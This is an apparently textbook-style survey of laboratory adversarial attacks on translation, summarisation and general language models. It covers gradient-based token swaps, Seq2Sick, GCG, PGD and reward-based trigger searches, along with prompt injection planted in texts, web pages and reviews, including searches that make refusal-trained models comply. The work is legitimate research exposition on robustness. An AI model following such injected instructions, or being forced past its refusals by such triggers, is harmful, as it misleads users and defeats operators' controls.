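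## Laboratory attacks on translation and summarisation models

A translation or summarisation model writes its output one token at a time, assigning a logit to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Each output position is therefore a classification problem with tens of thousands of labels, and an attacker can target any of them with methods that work on classifiers. Choosing a target is harder, because a sentence has many positions and most of them have to stay sensible.

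Suppose the booking site translates French reviews into English, and the diner with the cold soup wrote in French. The attacker might want to remove "cold" from the translation, replace it with "hot", or make "delicious" appear somewhere, regardless of the other words. Papers on translation call all three attacks targeted, but removing a word is not targeted in the strict sense, because any output without the word counts as a success.

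### Changing one word of a translation

In 2017 Facebook's translator turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused two Arabic words that differ by one character. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) cite the case in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* to show that some errors are much worse than others, since translating the greeting as "fish bicycle" would have been just as wrong but much less dangerous.

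"On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation" (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) attacked models that read text character by character and translate French, German or Czech into English. It extended HotFlip's gradient estimate, which covers replacing one character with another, to inserting a character, deleting one and swapping two neighbours. Inserting a letter moves the rest of the word along by one place, so the estimate can treat it as a series of replacements. To check the estimate, the researchers made the replacement it ranked highest in every word of the German test sentences and compared the predicted rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, so the estimate is rough but good enough for choosing which edits to try.

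Let $J(x, w)$ be the translator's loss on output word $w$ for input $x$, which is large when the translator assigns $w$ a low probability. An attack can try to remove $w$ by choosing edits that raise $J(x, w)$, or to replace it with $w'$ by choosing edits that lower $J(x, w')$. Ebrahimi and colleagues let both attacks change up to 20% of the characters. They rejected any edit that produced another real word, such as changing the German "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), because a correct translation should then change too.

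An attack that gets its word into the output by wrecking the rest of the sentence is not much use, so they also scored what was left. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how many words and short word sequences two texts share. If $T$ is the original translation, $T_p$ is the same text with only the target word changed, and $T_{adv}$ is the translation after the attack, the attack succeeds when

$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

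Suppose $T$ is "The waiter was rude and he brought us a cold soup". Changing only "cold" to "warm" gives a BLEU score of 0.81. If the attack also changes "rude" to "kind", the score is 0.48 and the ratio is 0.60. The attack then succeeds with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and fails with $\alpha$ at 0.7. The formula makes sense only when the target word has changed, because an unchanged translation would give a ratio above 1.

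Access to the model's gradients helped little when the attack only had to make the translation worse. On German, inserting random characters cut the translator's BLEU score (here out of 100) from about 32 to 4.3, and inserting characters chosen by gradient cut it to 3.9. Gradients helped much more when the attack had a specific target. To remove a chosen word from a translation out of French, the gradient attack needed an average of 1.9 character changes, compared with 7.7 for random editing.

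Replacing a word was much harder than removing one, and the difficulty depended on the probability the translator already gave the new word. With vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 words, most replacements have almost no chance of success, so Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked the candidates by the translator's own probabilities and targeted the word at a given rank. The success rate was more than ten times lower for the 100th-likeliest word than for the second-likeliest. In one success at rank 100, "competition" became "throwaway", but the attack had to scramble the German word almost beyond recognition, and the ratio was only 0.70.

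### Seq2Sick: a keyword anywhere in the output

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that the new word appear in a particular position. The attacker, who has full access to the model, picks one or more keywords and edits whole words of the input. The attack succeeds only if all the keywords appear somewhere in the output.

At each position $j$, keyword $k$ has a gap: the highest logit among all other words minus the logit of $k$. The keyword wins the position when its gap falls below zero. The loss takes each keyword's smallest gap over all positions and adds these up:

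$$L = \sum_{i} \min_{j} \max\Big(-\epsilon,\ \max_{y \neq k_i} z_j^{(y)} - z_j^{(k_i)}\Big)$$

Here $z_j^{(y)}$ is the logit of word $y$ at position $j$. This is a hinge loss, like the margin loss in T3, with $\epsilon$ in place of $\kappa$. The loss takes the minimum over positions, so the attack focuses on whichever position is easiest.

With two keywords the easiest place may be the same for both. Here are invented gaps for a three-word summary:

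| Position | Gap for "delicious" | Gap for "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The attack pushes both keywords towards position 2, but only one can have the highest logit there, and raising one keyword's logit widens the other's gap. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a mask. Once a keyword has the highest logit at some position, the mask sets the loss there to infinity for the remaining keywords. If "delicious" takes position 2, the attack has to target position 3 for "friendly", where the gap is 3.5.

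The attack then has to turn its optimised embeddings back into words. Cheng and colleagues tried running gradient descent on the embeddings and replacing each result with the nearest real word only at the end. This failed on all 100 texts they tested from Gigaword, a collection of news sentences. The nearest word can be far away in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a loss that was low at the optimised point may not be low at the word. Seq2Sick instead moves to real words at every step, so each new gradient starts from a text that someone could type. It also adds a penalty on the distance to the nearest word, which keeps the search close to real words.

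A further penalty limits how many words change. Let $\delta_i$ be the shift in word $i$'s embedding. The usual penalty, the sum of squared lengths, spreads the change across words because it is 9 when one word moves by 3 but only 3 when three words move by 1 each. Seq2Sick uses the group lasso, $\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert$, which is 3 in both cases. At each step it also shortens every shift by a fixed amount and sets any shift shorter than that amount to zero, leaving that word unchanged.

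Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on LSTM models they had trained to summarise news and to translate English into German. They drew the keywords at random from the output vocabulary after removing words like "the". The table gives success rates, with the average number of input words changed in brackets.

| Task and dataset | One keyword | Two keywords | Three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Gigaword | 99.8% (2.0) | 96.5% (5.0) | 43.0% (8.9) |
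| Summarisation, DUC2003 | 99.6% (2.3) | 87.6% (5.6) | 38.3% (9.4) |
| Summarisation, DUC2004 | 99.6% (2.2) | 87.8% (5.1) | 37.4% (9.3) |
| Translation, Multi30k | 100% (1.8) | 91.0% (4.0) | 69.6% (5.3) |

Making the output include one keyword requires very few changes to the input. A successful attack with three keywords changes an average of 5.3 words, nearly half the sentence, since the translation inputs average only 11.5 words. The edited text also becomes stranger with more keywords, and on DUC2003 its perplexity rises from 102 for the originals to 160 with one keyword and 352 with two.

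Cheng and colleagues argue that the edits preserve meaning because they changed an online sentiment tool's classification of only 2.2% of 500 sentences. This is weak evidence, since a news sentence can change its subject entirely and keep its tone. Their own examples also cast doubt on the claim. In one, the keywords were "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") and the English sentence described two men in swim trunks at a beach. The attack replaced three words, and one of the new words was "dog". When the keywords for a summary included "police", the attack put "detectives" or "cops" into the news story. Cheng and colleagues explain that the edited words and the keywords occur together in the training data.

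### When the keyword can go anywhere, rarer words are not much harder

Seq2Sick did worse on a transformer, the design behind current language models, than on the older LSTM design. Its success rate with one keyword was 17% lower. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, built an attack for transformers and tested it on Marian, a family of public translation models, with 1,000 English sentences to be translated into French and 1,000 into German.

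Their attack also looks for the easiest position, searching again at every step. It differs from Seq2Sick mainly in how it measures similarity. Seq2Sick compares words by the translator's own embeddings, which may not place synonyms close together. Sadrizadeh and colleagues train a layer that converts the translator's embeddings into those of a language model, GPT-2, and use the converted embeddings both to measure similarity and to find the nearest real word. They first run the attack with a heavy weight on similarity, and lower the weight only if the attack fails.

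In one test, the keyword was the same noun for every sentence. In the other, it was the 2nd, 10th or 100th most likely token at whichever position had the smallest gap.

| Keyword | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noun | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
| 2nd likeliest | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| 10th likeliest | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
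| 100th likeliest | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

The new attack got its keyword into the translation for over 75% of sentences in every test. Its success rate did not fall as the keyword became less likely, and Seq2Sick's fell only a little, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen a tenfold drop. The studies used different models, but they also set different tasks. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the attack to replace a particular word with a new one and leave the rest of the sentence intact. In the later tests, the keyword could appear anywhere, and the attack counted as a success even if the rest of the sentence was damaged. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues fixed the keyword's position in advance, the success rate dropped sharply.

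Oddly, the attack on the French model succeeded more often with less likely keywords. However, similarity to the original sentence fell from 0.91 for the second most likely keyword to 0.84 for the 100th.

An attack that succeeds in inserting a likely keyword may also do little harm. In one example, the target keyword was "programme". The original French translation called a rescue package a "plan de sauvetage", and the translation after the attack called it a "programme de sauvetage", which a reader would accept as the same thing. The new attack produced this change by altering a word at the far end of the sentence, while Seq2Sick replaced "package" with "Programs".

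### Successes that were correct translations

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation* that much of the reported success of these attacks consists of correct translations of sentences whose meaning the attacker has changed. For example, an attacker who wants "delicious" in the English version of a French review can simply write "délicieuse" in the French. Earlier studies compared the new translation with the correct translation of the original sentence, which is fair only if the edited sentence still means the same. Wu and colleagues call this the label-preserving assumption. The earlier attacks don't enforce it, since they can edit any word.

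Wu and colleagues measured the damage on an English-to-Chinese transformer with 1,418 news sentences. For attacks that insert a word, they counted a success as invalid if a bilingual dictionary showed that the edit had added an English equivalent of the keyword that was absent from the original. For attacks that remove a word, they counted a success as invalid if the edit had deleted the English word. The last column below multiplies the success rate by the share of successes that passed the check.

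| Attack | Goal | Success rate | Invalid share of successes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | Insert a word | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| TextFooler, white-box version | Insert a word | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| TextFooler, white-box version | Remove a word | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Targeted Flips | Remove a word | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |
| Random replacement of 30% of tokens | Remove a word | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |

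For Seq2Sick, $59.17\% \times (1 - 0.4422) = 33.0\%$, so the attack succeeded on about a third of the sentences. The true rate may be lower, because a dictionary can miss a loose equivalent such as "cops" for "police". After the correction, random replacement also beats Targeted Flips, a gradient method from 2020, though it changes far more of the sentence. The same check might lower the rates that Sadrizadeh and colleagues report, since they didn't control for added equivalents, though their similarity measure probably discourages some of these additions.

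Wu and colleagues then proposed stricter rules. The attacker picks a word in the source sentence that the translator gets right, and must edit the rest of the sentence so that the word's translation disappears. None of the word's dictionary translations may appear in the output, so that a synonym doesn't count as a mistake. The edited sentence must remain fluent and meaningful, because a word in a garbled sentence may have no correct translation.

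Wu and colleagues built an attack for these rules, TWGA, on the method of Guo and colleagues, which optimises a blend of words at each position. TWGA keeps the target word fixed and lowers the logits of all its translations at every output step until some other token leads by a margin. It also penalises text that two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, rate as unlikely. It then draws up to 100 texts from the optimised blend and keeps the first that works. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran the older attacks under the same rules, reversing Seq2Sick's loss so that it removed words.

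| Attack | LSTM, news | Transformer, news | Transformer, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWGA | 82.8% | 72.9% | 57.9% |
| Seq2Sick, reversed | 57.7% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Targeted Flips | 33.9% | 34.5% | – |
| TextFooler, white-box version | 45.1% | 32.8% | – |
| Random replacement | 14.9% | 10.6% | 8.2% |

The web set has 53,834 test cases, compared with about 2,300 in each news set, so its figures are steadier. On news, TWGA changed about 12% of the tokens.

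The success rates were calculated without checking whether the edited sentences met the rule about being meaningful. Wu and colleagues separately had people rate edited versions of 100 sentences on which every attack had succeeded. The raters found 6% of TWGA's versions meaningless, 60% mediocre and 34% meaningful. If those shares held for all of TWGA's successes against the transformer on news, its success rate would be about 69% without the meaningless sentences and about 25% with only the meaningful ones.

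The stricter rules solve the validity problem by changing the attacker's goal to removing a word from the translation, without controlling what replaces it. TWGA's 72.9% is therefore not a corrected version of Seq2Sick's 59.17%. An equally strict test of insertion would ban every source-language equivalent of the keyword from the edited text. The closest available figure is the 33% left after the dictionary check, but Seq2Sick might have found other successful edits if the rule had applied during the search.

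### Targets larger than a word

Changing one keyword may not change what a translation means, so *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) targets the meaning of the whole translation. The attack swaps words in the source text until a classifier assigns the translation to a different class. In the review example, a complaint could read as praise in English. The attack is strictly targeted only when there are two classes, because with more it accepts any change of class. It needs no access to the translator's weights. Untargeted attacks also lowered the quality of the translations, but they were notably less successful at changing the class.

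An attacker can also make a translator leave out part of a text. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) puts a second sentence after the original and searches for one word to join the two, so that the translator will omit the second. Of the attacks on translators, this one comes closest to having an exact string as its target, because the desired output is the translation of the first sentence alone. At each step the attack follows the gradient, lists the 20 tokens nearest to the result and keeps the one that gives the whole text the lowest perplexity.

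The attack succeeded on average for 76% of inputs on the English-to-French Marian model, 50% on the German one and 71% on mBART50, a multilingual translator. An older method that accepts any token did about equally well (75%, 52% and 71%), but its texts had nearly twice the perplexity. Choosing a natural word barely affected the success rate here, perhaps because many different words can trigger the omission.

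Longer sentences were harder to hide. On the French model, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with "it's all fake" and 58% of the time with an eleven-word sentence about not sharing a password. On the German model, the success rates were 70% and 14%. The scoring may explain part of this gap. An attack succeeds if the new translation is within five tokens of the original one, so it could succeed even if the model translated a three-word sentence in full. But the average BLEU score between the two translations was 0.96 or higher, so the model must have dropped the sentence in most of the successful attacks.

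### Language models as translators and summarisers

Two papers from 2026 use optimisation to make text harder to translate, without aiming for a particular mistranslation. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to replace tokens. Across five languages and three models, its edits cut an automatic quality score from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for plain paraphrasing. Kalikman and colleagues want harder benchmarks because the best translators score almost the same on the existing ones. Their search follows a model that predicts difficulty from the source text alone, so it has no information about which mistake the translator will make, and aiming it at a chosen word would take a different loss. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, Llama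 3.1 8B, to do similar rewriting.

Recent targeted attacks exploit a simpler weakness. A general language model translates because its prompt instructs it to, and it may also follow instructions in the text it is translating. Planting such an instruction, known as prompt injection, requires no gradients.

In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested prompt injection on the systems entered in the 2024 WMT competition, an annual machine translation contest. They gave the systems general-knowledge questions to translate, with an added sentence telling them to answer the questions instead. The language model GPT-4o mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. General models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B answered 46% of the questions, language models fine-tuned for translation 26%, and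 commercial online translators 14%.

The judge also labelled 6% to 7% of outputs as answers when there was no attack. Subtracting this baseline leaves about 40 percentage points for the general models, 20 for the fine-tuned ones and 7 for the online translators. Training a model to translate therefore seems to give real but incomplete protection.

More elaborate injections did more damage but achieved the attacker's goal less often. When Miceli-Barone and Sun wrapped the instruction in JSON, a data exchange format, the general models answered only 13% to 22% of the questions. The share of outputs that were neither a translation nor an answer rose from 6% with the plain instruction to between 20% and 31%. An untargeted attacker would count those outputs as successes, but they are useless to an attacker who wants an answer.

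All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones can have the same weakness. The Decoder's *The new Gemini based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that users could still make Translate answer a question after Google moved it to its Gemini models in late 2025.

Summarisers are vulnerable in their own way because they rely heavily on a document's opening sentences. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) exploits this by editing the opening. In an example from *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a news story opened with a new silicon design that raised efficiency by 40%. After one letter of "silicon" was replaced with a Cyrillic lookalike, the summary left out the whole opening sentence. One example does not show how often this works, but an attacker trying to hide a fact would need little more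 than a few tries.

Prompt injection also works on summarisers. Verma (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, hid instructions in the code of web pages, where visitors would not see them. The instructions altered summaries in over 29% of cases on Llama 4 Scout and 15% on Gemma 9B IT. An altered summary may not contain what the attacker wanted, so these rates are at best an upper limit on targeted success.

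*ObliInjection* (2025) tests an attack with an exact target, in a setting close to the booking-site example. A language model summarises up to 100 Amazon reviews of a product, and the attacker plants instructions in the reviews they control, without knowing the order in which the model will read them. The attack aims to replace the summary with "The product is useless!" For summaries of news from several outlets, the target is "The news is fake!" But a site owner would notice a one-line summary of 100 reviews much sooner than a single changed word.

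## Laboratory attacks that force a language model to write chosen text

Attacks on translators and summarisers distort the results of a single task, but a general language model writes whatever its input seems to call for, so an attacker can aim for any text. Suppose an attacker wants the booking site's model to reply "Best noodles in town" whatever the reviews contain. If the attacker has the model's weights, they can search for a trigger that makes this reply likely. The search needs a way to score each trigger and a way to choose the next one to try.

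### The token-forcing loss

Like a translator, a language model chooses each token by probabilities that depend on the input and on what it has written so far. For an input $x$ and target tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities at each step. The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

$$L(x) = -\log \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

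If a model gives the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.432 and the loss is 0.84. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the model picks its tokens. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so it is certain to write the target because each target token has more than half of the probability. With sampling, the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes the target 43% of the time.

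Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, point out that greedy decoding must give the target once the probability of the whole target reaches 0.5, a loss of 0.69, because each target token then has a probability of at least 0.5. Above that loss, one attack can succeed while another with a lower loss fails. For example, target token probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.45 give a loss of 0.82, but greedy decoding will not produce the target if another token has a probability of 0.5 at the third step. Researchers therefore use the loss to guide the search and then run the model to see what it writes.

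The attacker can compute the loss by placing the target after the input and running the model once. This gives the probability of each target token, assuming the model has already written the earlier ones. Scoring a real reply would take more computation, because the attacker would have to generate it token by token and, to get a gradient, backpropagate through every step.

An attack that targets only the text "Best noodles in town" doesn't control what the model writes next, so the model might add "according to nobody". To get only the target sentence, the attacker has to include the model's end-of-turn marker in the target. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which makes models repeat an answer from a document, includes the marker in every target. One of its three models needed the marker, and the other two behaved the same with or without it.

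### ARCA: one position at a time

Jones and colleagues built ARCA to audit models by finding inputs that lead to surprising outputs. When the auditor fixes a target output in advance, ARCA searches for a prompt that makes the model write it. It goes through the prompt one position at a time, keeping the other tokens fixed. At each position, it uses a gradient estimate to rank the vocabulary by how much each token would raise the target's probability, runs the model on the top few, and keeps the best one. It stops when the model's greedy output matches the target or after a set number of rounds.

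HotFlip takes its gradient at the current token, whereas ARCA puts several random tokens in that position and averages their gradients. The invented example used above for HotFlip shows why this can help. Its loss was $L(a, b) = 3 - a + \frac{1}{2}a^2 - b$, and HotFlip's estimate wrongly ranked "chilly" at $(2, 0)$ above "cool" at $(0, 1)$. The gradient at any point is $(a - 1, -1)$, so if ARCA draws three random words whose first coordinates are 0, 1 and 2, the average gradient is $(0, -1)$. The estimated change in the loss is then 0 for "chilly" and −1 for "cool", and both estimates are correct. A real model's loss has a far more complicated shape, but the average still reflects more of it than a single gradient does.

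One test used the names of the 100 US senators as harmless targets. Jones and colleagues barred prompts from sharing a token with the name, because the search could otherwise have found a prompt for the model to copy. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that takes a single gradient at the current token, and ran each search five times on two older models, GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The rates are averages over different prompt lengths.

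| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

The Gumbel-softmax attack of Guo and colleagues, which had worked very well against classifiers, never had a success rate above 5%. Limiting the prompts to lowercase tokens lowered ARCA's success rate by 17 percentage points on both models. Without that limit, many of the successful prompts were lists of capitalised words. Some successful prompts also led to false statements. For example, a prompt about Oklahoma made GPT-2 name a senator from Texas.

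### Solutions that the searches missed

When a search fails, either no input produces the target or the search is too weak to find one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguished these cases by building tests known to have solutions. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of each of a set of Wikipedia snippets and recorded which token GPT-2 wrote next. After some snippets, GPT-2 almost always writes the same token. For example, it usually writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it may close a bracket instead if the earlier text opened one. They chose as the target a rare token that appeared with a frequency of one in a million, then tested whether each search could find any input that produced it.

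ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and the attack of Guo and colleagues solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The tests used only GPT-2 because the brute-force step takes a lot of computation, but Carlini and colleagues expected the same searches to do no better on models that are harder to attack. They concluded that researchers could not treat these failures as evidence that a model was robust. They also conjectured that a better search would succeed where these had failed, and GCG appeared a month later.

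### GCG, step by step

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The algorithm starts with a trigger of 20 placeholder tokens and repeats the following steps 500 times:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the input followed by the target. The gradient gives an estimate, for each of the 20 positions, of how much every token in the vocabulary would change the loss if it stood there.
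2. For each position, list the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
3. Make 512 copies of the trigger. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the exact loss for each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new trigger.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million possible single swaps at each step. GCG's lists narrow these to 5,120, and it tests about a tenth of those. Over 500 steps, the model scores 256,000 triggers. The same number of blind guesses would solve about 23% of the tests that Carlini and colleagues built, in which each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success. GCG replaces the old trigger with the new one even if the new one has a higher loss, so the loss can rise between steps.

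GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt. Both use HotFlip's estimate to draw up a shortlist of token swaps and the exact loss to choose from it. But AutoPrompt picks one position and tests swaps only there, while GCG spreads its 512 tests over all the positions. Zou and colleagues ran both methods with the same settings and found that this made a large difference. Part of the reason may be that one position has a shortlist of only 256 tokens, so AutoPrompt can't find 512 different swaps to test in a step.

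The attacks had two kinds of target. In the first, the model had to write an exact string, 16 tokens long on average, and the trigger was the attacker's entire message. In the second, the trigger followed a request that the model's developers had trained it to refuse, and the attack succeeded if the reply made a reasonable attempt at the request. The table gives the results for 100 strings and 100 requests, with a separate trigger search for each.

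| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact string | Vicuna-7B, request | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues' attack | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The search methods differed much more in forcing exact strings than in getting a model to comply with requests. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt nearly matched GCG when many different replies counted as success, but fell far behind when only one did. These 2023 results were the first high success rates for long exact strings, but both models had seven billion parameters, and newer models have long since replaced them.

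Like the method of Wallace and colleagues, GCG can search for one trigger that works on many inputs. It starts with a single input and adds the next only when the trigger works on all the earlier ones. A trigger that Zou and colleagues built this way on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 56% for triggers built separately for each request. This is surprising because a trigger that only has to work on one request should be easier to find. The loss covered only the opening of the reply, so a trigger tuned to a single request probably can force that opening without controlling the rest. Triggers built on many requests also worked on some commercial models whose internals Zou and colleagues could not access.

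### Blending tokens, or doing without gradients

GCG changes one token per step and needs 512 runs of the model to choose it. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) notes that relaxation methods, which optimise a blend of tokens as Guo and colleagues do, can change all the positions at once. But in Zou and colleagues' tests, the attack of Guo and colleagues never made a model write an exact target string. Neither did PEZ, which also follows the gradient but rounds to real tokens before each run of the model.

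Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, attribute the weakness of these methods to how they handled the gap between a blend and a real token. Their method, PGD, gives each position a list of weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each step moves the weights along the gradient, then to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. If the gradient update leaves weights of 0.7, 0.5, 0.05 and −0.1, this correction subtracts 0.1 from each and replaces negative results with zero, giving 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. A softmax would have left some weight on every token. A second correction concentrates the weights further, for example to 0.8 and 0.2. Finally, PGD takes the heaviest token at each position, computes the exact loss of that real trigger and keeps the best one so far.

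On one prompt for Falcon 7B Instruct, the corrections cut the candidate tokens from about 65,000 to about ten per position. The first correction probably accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the second and letting the trigger vary in length lowered the average loss on Vicuna 1.3 7B from 0.092 to 0.078, a drop about the size of the statistical error.

After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna 1.3 7B, PGD had succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and the attack of Guo and colleagues on 40%. GCG took only about 18 steps in that time, while PGD takes 28 steps a second. The comparison slightly favors PGD, because Geisler and colleagues ran it on 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them. They counted successes by matching set phrases in the replies. The 40% is ten times the rate that Zou and colleagues found for the same attack on a Vicuna model, possibly because Geisler and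 colleagues tried 256 configurations of it. Even PGD can search for a long time without improving the real trigger, because a blend of tokens can have a low loss when no actual token sequence near it does.

Random search doesn't use the gradient. It changes a token or two at random, computes the loss, and keeps the change if the loss has fallen. Ben-Tov and Sharif group it with genetic algorithms, which also need only the loss, so an attacker can use either without the model's weights if they can see its token probabilities. Most of the changes random search tries are useless. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters by replacing GCG's gradient shortlist with random swaps on Llama 3 8B and leaving the rest of the algorithm alone. The random version did worse with both objectives they tried. Controlled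 comparisons are needed to tell which kind of search is best for a given amount of computing.

### Which output to aim for

The attacker also has to choose a target. For the booking site, the attacker may want a summary that recommends the restaurant. Forcing an exact sentence fixes wording that the attacker doesn't care about, and some other recommendation might be much easier to get from the model. Attackers therefore usually force only an agreeable opening, such as "This restaurant is excellent", and let the model continue. Zou and colleagues chose the opening for this reason, and also because the same form of opening fits many requests, unlike an exact answer.

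The target opening has to be specific to the request. If it were only the word "Certainly", the search could find a trigger that makes the model drop the reviews and write something unrelated, such as a soup recipe, that also begins with "Certainly". Zou and colleagues therefore had the opening repeat the content of the request.

A model forced to begin with "This restaurant is excellent" can still go on to criticize the food and service. In one case from a 2025 paper by Geisler and colleagues, a trigger gave the forced opening a probability above 60%, but the model then did nothing the attacker wanted. They call an objective that targets only the opening inconsistent, because a lower loss does not reliably bring more success, so even a perfect search may fail.

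Their remedy is to score whole replies. A judge model gives each reply $y$ a reward between 0 and 1, and the search looks for the trigger with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x')}\big[\text{Reward}(y)\big]$$

The expectation runs over everything the model might write, so nobody can compute it exactly. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, estimates its gradient from a few replies. With $K$ replies $y_1, \dots, y_K$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the loss becomes

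$$L(x') = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log P(y_i \mid x'), \qquad w_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Each reply's weight is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. Suppose the model writes four summaries, and the judge scores how strongly each recommends the restaurant:

| Summary | Reward | Average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mixed, leaning positive | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
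| Mixed, leaning negative | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Complaint about the soup | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Lowering this loss makes the warm summary more likely and the other three less likely. The loss is a weighted sum of token-forcing losses, some with their signs reversed, and the targets come from the model itself. If all four summaries were complaints, every weight would be zero and the loss could not guide the search. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the average, so that the search at least makes all four less likely.

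The attack uses up to four replies at each step: one that starts with a fixed opening, one random sample, the greedy reply, and the most successful reply found so far. On Llama 3 8B, adding only the random sample to the fixed opening left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the best reply so far raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%.

The table compares the two objectives on 200 requests of the kind that developers train models to refuse. GCG and PGD each kept their other settings unchanged.

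| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, reward | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Using the reward gives a higher success rate in every row, and on Llama 3 8B it more than doubles GCG's rate. With GCG, however, the same judge supplied the reward and scored the final replies, so the search could have exploited that judge's errors. Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples and found no sign of a systematic problem. The PGD results are better evidence that the gains are real, because that search took its reward from a different judge and still improved on all five models, though only slightly on Llama 2.

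The choice of objective mattered more than the gradient. With the reward as its objective, GCG with random swaps clearly beat ordinary GCG, which uses a gradient and a fixed opening, though it did worse than GCG that used the reward with a gradient shortlist. Most surprisingly, GCG also did well when it used the gradient of the fixed opening to propose swaps and the reward to choose among them. Testing 512 swaps at each step probably yields enough good options however they are proposed.

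Because the reward can measure any property, it suits a target like "the summary recommends the restaurant" better than a fixed opening does. It works poorly for an exact string, because every reply scores zero until the model happens to write that string. The token-forcing loss, by contrast, falls even when the string's probability rises only from one in a billion to one in a million.

### What makes a target hard to reach

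Longer targets are harder because the model has to get every token right. If all the target tokens are equally probable, a 50% chance of success under sampling requires a probability of 0.79 per token for a three-token target, 0.96 for a 16-token target, and 0.98 for the longest string in Zou and colleagues' test, which has 44 tokens. This calculation exaggerates the effect of length for ordinary sentences, because earlier words make later ones easier to predict. For example, a model that has written "Best noodles in" is already likely to add "town".

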